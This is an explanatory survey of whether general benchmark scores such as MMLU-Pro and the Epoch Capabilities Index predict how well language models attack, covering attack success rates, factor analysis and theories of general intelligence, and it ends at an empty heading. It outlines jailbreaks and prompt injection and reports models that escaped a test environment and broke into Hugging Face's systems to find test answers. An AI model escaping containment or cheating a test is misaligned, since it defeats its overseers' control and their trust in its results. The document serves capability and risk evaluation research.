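# Whether a general capability score predicts how dangerous an AI model is as an attacker

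## Capability scores, attacks and what it means to predict

Developers and outside evaluators measure large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so its results can be compared across models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so researchers summarise a model's performance in a single number, called a general capability score. The score either combines results from many benchmarks or comes from one broad benchmark that stands in for the rest.

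Language models can also carry out attacks, such as talking another model out of its safety rules, breaking into software and deceiving people. It is unclear whether a score built on exam questions and coding exercises predicts how well a model does these things, and narrower skills might predict it better. The answer matters most to people who have to judge a new model before anyone has seen it carry out an attack.

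### Two kinds of general score

The simpler kind is a single broad exam. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* as a harder successor to MMLU, an older exam on which most of the leading models scored between 86% and 87%. It has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including mathematics, law, engineering and psychology. They removed every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models could answer, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, which cuts the expected score from guessing from 25% to about 10%. The new exam separated the models' scores more widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o's 72.6% was the best score at the time.

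A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models well once they approach full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this problem. The index puts 41 benchmarks of differing difficulty on one scale, and a model scores higher if it does better on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means nothing on its own, but a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, but warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. This could be true of a model trained mainly to attack.

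A single capability score is attractive mostly because it takes less work to produce and is available sooner. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Ordinary benchmark results are often the first evidence they have. Attack tests take longer to build because they need a target, software that lets the model act on it, a sealed environment and a way to decide whether the attack worked. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, leaves both red-team tests (attacks that evaluators stage to find weaknesses) and tests of AI agents out of its general guidance for evaluators, partly because agents raise extra problems of this sort. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that a composite score lets researchers follow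 trends over longer periods without relying on a single benchmark.

Regulation already allows some use of the shortcut. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for a full evaluation of most serious risks. A company can skip parts of that evaluation if its model scores no higher than an already accepted model on "light-weight benchmarks" and meets some other conditions. The code calls for relevant benchmarks but does not name a general score, and whether a general score is relevant to attacks is an empirical question.

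### Attackers and their targets

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a person or system, called the target, do something that the person or the system's owner does not want. The attacker is the model that carries it out.

When the target is another AI model, the attack is usually a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help build a phishing site. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the target will read. For example, an email assistant might open a message with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and follow them.

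In an attack on software, by contrast, a model might find a flaw in the code of an online shop and use it to read the customer database. Models have also attacked real systems outside the laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

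People are the remaining target. A model that poses as a colleague and persuades an employee to approve a false invoice has attacked a person, even if every computer involved works as it should. The European Commission's code treats cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate risks, and the skills involved seem different enough that a score could predict one but not the other.

The usual measure of an attacker's results is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals on which at least one permitted attempt succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many attempts are permitted. An attack that works 1% of the time on a given goal will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹²,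 or 98%. The paper uses 392 because an earlier study allowed one jailbreak method 392 tries per goal and a rival method only one, then reported the results, 89% against 31%, as showing that the first method was better.

The number of tries per goal also changes how far apart two attackers appear. If one attacker succeeds on 1% of tries and another on 5%, they score 1% and 5% with one try per goal, 22% and 72% with 25 tries, and 98% and practically 100% with 392. A general score could therefore appear to predict attack success well at 25 tries and be useless at 392, even though the attackers are the same.

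The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time. A judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly can still report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

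### Ability and danger

A model can be very good at attacking without being very dangerous. The European Commission's code lists capabilities as only one source of risk. Others are propensities, such as a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and affordances, which cover the tools and computing power a model can reach and how closely people oversee it. The code also includes the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

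Capability scores don't measure whether a model is willing to help with attacks, who has access to it or what resources they have. Suppose the strongest model refuses to help with attacks and runs only on its developer's servers, where staff monitor its use. A weaker model that anyone can download, strip of its refusals and run as a thousand copies may well be the bigger threat. If so, a general score that correctly ranked the two models by their ability to attack would still rank them wrongly by danger.

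To study ability alone, researchers have to remove the effect of willingness. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) did this in the largest test of whether general capability correlates with success in jailbreaking. Models with safety training tend to refuse to attack other models, so the team first retrained 22 of them to remove the refusals. Language models then attacked other language models in more than 600 pairings, with up to 25 tries per goal, and the team used MMLU-Pro as the general capability score. The results describe what a willing model can do, which is the right measure for studying ability but not a full measure of danger.

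### Correlation, variance and principal components

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Much of the research on benchmarks uses Spearman's version, which uses only rank order. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a general score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 as attackers. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here it gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.815 between the maths scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that are meant to measure much the same thing.

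Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Its square, called the variance explained, is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.80 explains 64% of the variance. At that correlation, if attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predictions from the general score will still have a typical error of 12 points (20 × √(1 − 0.64)).

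Researchers usually combine scores from many tests using principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. Ren and colleagues used it to build a general score from 12 benchmarks. They rescaled the models' scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, found the weights that spread the models out most, and added up each model's weighted scores. With only two positively correlated tests, the weights are both about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both tests gets a score of 1.41.

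The share of variance the component captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate. For b tests that all correlate with one another at the same positive level r, the share is (1 + (b − 1)r)/b. Two tests that correlate at 0.80 give 90%. Two uncorrelated tests still give 50%, so a large percentage from only a few tests is not impressive. In the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first component captured 70.8% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. For 12 tests with r = 0.675, the formula gives 70.2%. The two findings therefore give almost the same information, and we can't tell from either why the benchmarks correlate.

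### Why researchers use the logit

Benchmark scores and attack success rates are proportions, so they must lie between 0 and 1. A sloped straight line fitted to them will, if extended far enough, predict impossible values such as a success rate of 110%. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this by converting a proportion p into the logarithm of its odds, which can take any value. It also stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is a step of 0.41 logits, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 is a step of 2.5, although both are ten percentage points. This stretching makes sense if failures are what count, because the first step removes a fifth of them and the second removes ten in every eleven. Panfilov and colleagues put both attack success and MMLU-Pro scores on this scale, and the capability gap in their scaling law is the attacker's logit score minus the target's.

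With the 50 goals they used, the transformation gives one lucky attempt near the top of the scale about nine times as much weight as one in the middle. Moving from 25 successes to 26 adds 0.08 logits, while moving from 48 to 49 adds 0.71. A perfect 50 out of 50 has no finite logit.

Equal steps in logits may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives the example of a maths test. If a person's chance of outscoring a rival rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the logit rises from 0 to 1 to 2, but the person has not necessarily gained two equal units of mathematical ability.

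### Three claims that are easy to run together

"General capability predicts attack success" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that general scores and attack success correlate among the models tested so far. This describes past results. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such statements to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes that survival was higher on the new drug in the trial, but the claim that it will do better for other patients is an inference and needs more support.

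The corresponding inference for AI is that a general score predicts attack success for a new model, one that wasn't used to fit the relationship. A high correlation can be a poor guide to this if the tested models differ too much from one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but cautions that correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years. Almost any test will rank GPT-2 XL, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. An evaluator usually has to compare models released around the same time, whose general scores are close together. If the correlation is 0.90 across all models, it drops to about 0.57 among models whose general scores spread only a third as widely, even when the underlying relationship is the same. To test the inference fairly, an evaluator can leave some models out of the fitting, predict their attack results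 from their general scores, and compare the predictions with the actual results.

The strongest claim is that raising a model's general capability causes it to become a better attacker. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations of why benchmark scores correlate. Models may have some underlying general ability, akin to IQ in humans, in which case a developer who improves it would probably improve attacks too. Or companies may simply work on every domain at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so that scores rise together. In that case, a general score could still predict attack success quite well as long as companies kept spending on all domains, but a developer could make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at breaking into a server. Correlations among finished models fit both explanations. Distinguishing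 between them requires changing what a model trains on and then measuring its attack success again.

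## How much of benchmark performance one factor explains

Estimates of how much of benchmark performance a single factor explains range from a third to 90%, partly because researchers study different models and benchmarks, and partly because they define "explains" differently. If one factor explained everything, a model's result on any benchmark would predict its result on every other, and the only remaining question would be whether benchmark results also predict success in attacks. If it explains half, two models with the same general score can still differ a lot in particular skills, possibly including attacking.

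### From a table of scores to a factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tabulates scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 246 of the 546 model-benchmark pairs have a score, mostly because the early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers no longer report results on the older ones. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems), MATH (competition maths), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

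Correlating every pair of the five benchmarks gave ten correlations, all positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Across a wider set of eight benchmarks, Krakauer found that all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix give the variance that each principal component captures, and they add up to the number of benchmarks. Five unrelated benchmarks would have five eigenvalues of 1, while five benchmarks that ranked and spaced the models identically would have one eigenvalue of 5 and four of 0. Krakauer's eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component captured 4.50/5, or 90%, of the variance. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it (0.44 to 0.46), so the component is nearly the same as a plain average of the standardised scores.

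Random numbers also produce a first eigenvalue above 1, because some columns will correlate by chance, especially if the table has few rows. Parallel analysis measures how large the eigenvalues can get by chance. Krakauer shuffled each column separately 10,000 times, which breaks any link between benchmarks, and recalculated the eigenvalues each time. A component passes if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones. The first component passed, with an eigenvalue of 4.50 against a threshold of 2.06. The second failed, with 0.35 against a threshold of 1.48.

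There could still be a second factor, because parallel analysis is nearly unable to detect a smaller one when the general factor is very strong. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5, and the first was 4.50, so the other four totaled 0.50 and no second component could have reached the threshold of 1.48. The same is true of six of the seven analyses in which Krakauer ran this test.

Many researchers use factor analysis instead of principal components. Principal components divide up all the variance in the table, while factor analysis first sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark, such as noise or the effect of a peculiar skill, and looks for factors only in the rest. Some researchers then report a factor's share of the total variance, and others report its share of the variance that benchmarks have in common, which is always larger.

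### How the ECI copes with missing results

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of models' benchmark scores, and nobody has one for recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can handle missing scores. Its dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills 19% of the cells.

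Their method borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

or, on the logit scale, simply α(C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model that goes from an ECI of 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same model should go from 25% to 72%.

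Models that share no benchmark can still be compared on the same scale if other models link their benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. The logit of 0.73 is about 1, so A is 10 points above the first difficulty and 10 points below the second, which puts the benchmarks 20 points apart. If model B scores 50% on the easier benchmark and model C scores 50% on the harder one, C is 20 points more capable than B. This assumes that A's relative performance on the two benchmarks is fairly typical. If its developer had trained it specially for the harder benchmark, that benchmark would seem easier than it is, and the estimate of C's capability would be too low. One unusual model distorts the estimates less when many models link each pair of benchmarks.

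Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation skips empty cells, so nobody has to guess the missing scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. Epoch also requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

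The index has grown from 41 to 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, and it takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. Two of the 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking, so correlating the ECI with hacking results is slightly circular.

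The index's formula assumes that each model has a single capability level, so only how well the formula fits the benchmark scores can be evidence for a general factor. Ho and colleagues found that it explained on average 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

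A harder test is to predict something that was not used in the fit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that a combined score predicts better than a typical single benchmark, although capability and time horizon both rise steadily with release date, which helps any prediction of this kind. Epoch AI has since added time horizons to the index, so nobody can repeat the test on the current version.

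### Three factors or one

The early factor analyses seem to contradict each other. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that ability was "not monolithic". It found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance.

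Much of the difference comes from how the two teams divided up the variance. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a routine step that redistributes the variance among the factors so that each task belongs mainly to one. After rotation, a general factor can show up only as correlations between the other factors. In their results, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

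The average correlation between tests gives a fairer comparison. If b tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must capture at least (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. The average correlation was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data, so the first component captured at least 58% of the variance. It was 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data, so the minimum was 75%. Both tables therefore had a large first component, and they differ far less than the headline figures of 33% and 65.6% suggest.

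Neither analysis settles how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues had barely more models than tasks, and several of the models were different sizes of the same system. Their three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want 0.95. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities under the general one, but that model failed outright. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted badly. Their final model had a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, with extra links between three pairs of tests.

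A low correlation between two tests does not necessarily mean that they measure separate skills. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from the same MMLU elementary mathematics exam, while the tests of ethics and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.99.

### More varied benchmarks, a smaller share

Ilić and Gignac used only text-based tests, and they warn that this probably inflated the general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, covers a much more varied set of benchmarks, including some where models operate a computer, watch videos or run a factory in a game. Its first component captured only about half the variance. All the main benchmarks had positive weights in that component, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it was still general, but much weaker than in most other studies.

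*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a higher figure, based on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark correlated with the factor at more than 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each.

The variety of the benchmarks can't fully explain the gap, however. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, which is a surprisingly small drop. If all 15 benchmarks correlated at the overall median of 0.73, the first component would capture about 75% of the variance, not half.

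The two Epoch AI analyses use the same collection of results but filter it differently. For the correlations, Epoch AI kept benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, and some of those benchmarks cover models as old as GPT-2 XL. For the principal components, it kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, so the remaining models are closer in ability. That narrower range alone would lower the correlations between benchmarks.

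Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in its table before calculating the components, so it estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbours in the data. These estimates can strengthen the table's existing pattern if the neighbours are good matches, or add noise that weakens the first component if they are not. The figure of one half is therefore less certain than the 75% from Haznitrama and colleagues, though it comes from benchmarks that more closely resemble the range of things people now use models for.

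Epoch AI also found a second component, which is more relevant to attacks than the first but was borderline significant in parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at simulated office work (a weight of 0.42) and at operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35 on two benchmarks), and low if they were good at understanding video (−0.35) or at very hard mathematics (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic had focused on coding and agentic work, where the model acts over many steps, and that this did not carry over to advanced mathematics.

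Breaking into a server is also a long task on a computer, and it is closer to the positive end of this component than to the negative end. Two models with the same general score but different amounts of Claudiness might well differ as attackers in a way that a single score can't show. This is a guess based on one borderline component in models from 2024 and 2025.

Haznitrama and colleagues give a sharper example of a skill that the general score doesn't capture. They tested ten models on three kinds of puzzle that psychologists use to test people. The models' average performance across the puzzles correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But their results on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with that benchmark average when the puzzles were shown as images. With ten models, that estimate is very rough. Still, it shows that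 the average on a set of tests can correlate strongly with the general score even when results on one of the tests barely do.

### Taking out release date and model size

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone could produce a general factor across models from 2019 to 2025, even among otherwise unrelated skills.

Krakauer tested how much of his 90% was due to release date. For each of the five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line between release date and score and kept only the difference between each model's score and the line. A model that scored 60% on MATH when the line predicted 50% got +10. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores, so this step removed much of the variance. The differences still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component captured 77% of their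 variance.

A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date tends to be unusually good at coding too. This is the best evidence so far that a general score can separate models released around the same time, which is what an evaluator usually needs, but it rests on 19 models. Subtracting a straight-line trend also can't fully remove progress that speeds up or slows down, and whatever remains will look like shared ability.

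Model size is another possible explanation. Developers often release a large model alongside a small one, and the large one tends to score higher on every benchmark. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argued that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. His sample was the largest of any of these studies, with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and their results on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark.

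His ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When he subtracted the score predicted by model size from each subtask score, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which puts scores on a logit scale and lets model size influence the factors directly. In that model no single factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

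Kearns's own comparisons don't support his conclusion from this that the general factor was illusory. When he fitted a version with the logit scale but without size, its three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size. So the dominant factor broke up because of the change of scale, not the addition of size. Adding size did improve the model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. The model with size also beat an approach based on principal components at predicting 12 of 19 held-out subtasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64).

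The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is the more useful result. Size accounts for part of what the subtasks have in common, but a good part is not explained by size. A general score that partly tracks size can still predict well when an evaluator compares a large model with a small one, but it will help less with two models of the same size.

### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained among the five benchmarks after he removed the first component. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. He reads the first pair as a reasoning cluster and the second as an execution cluster, meaning step-by-step arithmetic and code. Correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, for example −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, models gain in one skill partly by losing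 in another.

Some of this is an artefact of the arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence of trade-offs. The two clusters stand out from that background, but they may not be stable. Krakauer repeated the calculation for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and from April to September 2024, with seven models in each group, and the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 to 0.13.

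The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline in the share of variance that the first component explains. On four of the same five benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond), that share was 92% among eight models from the earlier period, 80% among seven from the later one, and 64% among models released after that, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers, who used to follow one approach of building ever larger models on more data, have begun to specialise.

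The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence for a general factor. In Krakauer's shuffling test, which used seven models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance in 5% of the shuffled tables. Chance produces larger first components when there are fewer models, so four models with no general factor could quite easily have given the same figure. The second eigenvalue Krakauer lists for this group, 1.88, also can't be right on the usual scale, because the four eigenvalues add up to 4 and a 64% share for the first leaves only 1.44 for the other three. He treats the second factor as a suggestion that needs more data.

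The earlier part of the decline is slightly better supported. Across all five benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Specialisation would explain this, but so would benchmarks that had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and a benchmark on which most models do well no longer separates them, so it correlates less with the other benchmarks. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to give the newer models harder tests of the same skills.

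Both problems affect MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that Panfilov and colleagues used in their jailbreaking study. Among the few models in Krakauer's table with results on both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, the two scores had a correlation of 0.04. HumanEval scores were close to the maximum by then, so this figure probably understates the correlation between knowledge and coding ability. But MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions and doesn't require a model to write and run a program, so it may be a weaker guide to attacks that need working code than to attacks that need only conversation.

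## What a general factor is and what it can explain

A large first component shows that models' results on different benchmarks rise and fall together, but not why. The reason determines whether skill at attacking has to improve along with other abilities. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about why people's scores on different mental tests also rise and fall together, and most of their explanations can be adapted to language models.

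### One cause behind every test

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) gave the classic explanation that a single general factor, which psychologists call g, contributes to every test. In this model, each score is the sum of g, noise, and a factor that affects only that test. These test-specific factors don't correlate with one another, so g accounts for all the correlation between tests.

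This leads to the testable prediction that the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with g. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first test should then correlate with the third and fourth at 0.63 and 0.54, and the second should correlate with them at 0.56 and 0.48. The ratio is 7 to 6 in both cases. Spearman called a table of correlations with constant ratios like these a hierarchy, and took it as proof of a general factor.

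His own data fitted well, but larger and more varied data did not. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict. Psychologists therefore added group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and kept g as the factor behind them. Arthur Jensen, one of the main defenders of g, wrote in a 1998 book that it was "perhaps best regarded as a source of variance in performance" (quoted in *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Researchers have suggested that this source might be processing speed, working memory or brain size. According to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), none of these has been generally accepted as the single cause.

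### Many causes, none of them general

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that Spearman's pattern can appear without a general factor. He used dice so that he knew what caused the scores. Each "test" score was the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlated because some dice counted towards both. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them, their expected correlation is s/√(n₁n₂). One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so their expected correlation was 0.24.

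Thomson arranged 145 dice into ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class, and ran Spearman's check for a hierarchy on the totals. A perfect hierarchy should give 1, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not show whether general ability existed.

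He had arranged those dice by hand, but random overlap also works, and he later developed that version. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements of equal importance, and each test draws on a random half of them. Two tests will share about 25 elements, so their expected correlation is 25/√(50 × 50), or 0.5. By the formula (1 + (b − 1)r)/b, the first component of ten such tests then explains 55% of the variance. But each element has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten tests, so there is probably no element that all ten share.

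If each test draws on 82 of the 100 elements, the expected correlation between tests is 0.82, and the first component of five such tests accounts for about 86% of the variance. This is close to the 90% that Krakauer found for five AI benchmarks. But about 37 of the elements are then in all five tests, so the example no longer shows that a strong first component can arise without any element common to all the tests.

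If test scores are sums of independent elements, as in Thomson's account, the first eigenvalue can't exceed the number of tests that the most widely used element enters. Krakauer found a first eigenvalue of 4.50 for five benchmarks, so on this account at least one element probably entered all five, although 19 models are too few to be sure. Progress over time is the obvious candidate. After Krakauer removed the trend in release dates, the first component captured 77% of the variance, an eigenvalue of about 3.85. Elements that each enter only four of the five benchmarks could produce an eigenvalue of that size.

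The statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated Thomson's argument on a larger scale in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests, each drawing on several hundred of the abilities. In the first run, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for having only one factor. The average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%.

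Thomson's model has several problems as an account of real minds. Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though a narrow test should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks seem to overlap a great deal. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if every ability uses a broad sample of shared parts. Shalizi adds that the model makes g look too strong, because his simulated tests passed a one-factor check that real intelligence tests fail.

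Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces and renamed them. If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂), which is Spearman's product of loadings with √p as each test's loading. Tredoux argues that an element able to help with any test is already a small piece of general intelligence. This objection seems right for the random version, but it doesn't apply to the original dice, because none of them was used in more than half the tests.

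The disagreement is hard to settle with test scores. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, compared Spearman's model with a modern version of Thomson's and found the two statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about the brain. Shalizi suggests a possible way to distinguish them in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). With a single factor and no noise, everyone's scores would lie along one line, whereas Thomson's model has no such restriction if there are more abilities than tests. Real scores contain noise, and Shalizi leaves open whether the idea would work in practice.

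### Abilities that help each other, and bottlenecks

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism, and their model comes from the mathematics that biologists use for species in an ecosystem. Each ability x has its own growth rate a and its own limit K, and M is the strength of the help it gets from each of the others:

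dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

An ability stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where xᵢ is its level, Kᵢ is its own limit and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. A person with a high limit for memory therefore ends up somewhat better at everything. The team simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew every limit independently. When the abilities didn't help each other, their final levels didn't correlate. When M was 0.05 for every pair, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well.

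In this model, people can have the same general score for different reasons. One may have started with an exceptional memory and another with a gift for language, while a third had no weak point. Two language models could also have equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for different reasons, and they might then differ as attackers.

Kovacs and Conway defend another explanation, process overlap theory, which they proposed in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. But they think the most widely shared ones are executive processes, such as keeping attention on a task, and that these act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses concentration will fail a verbal puzzle and a spatial one alike, however good their vocabulary or spatial skills. There are several executive processes, and none has to be used in every test.

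The theory explains why tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability. Once concentration is no longer the limit, results depend more on specific skills. Language models might have a similar bottleneck. A model that forgets its instructions after a few steps will fail long tasks in accounting, programming and hacking. If models stopped forgetting, their skills in those areas would correlate less. This is another possible reason for the falling share of variance that Krakauer found in newer models.

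### A summary or a cause

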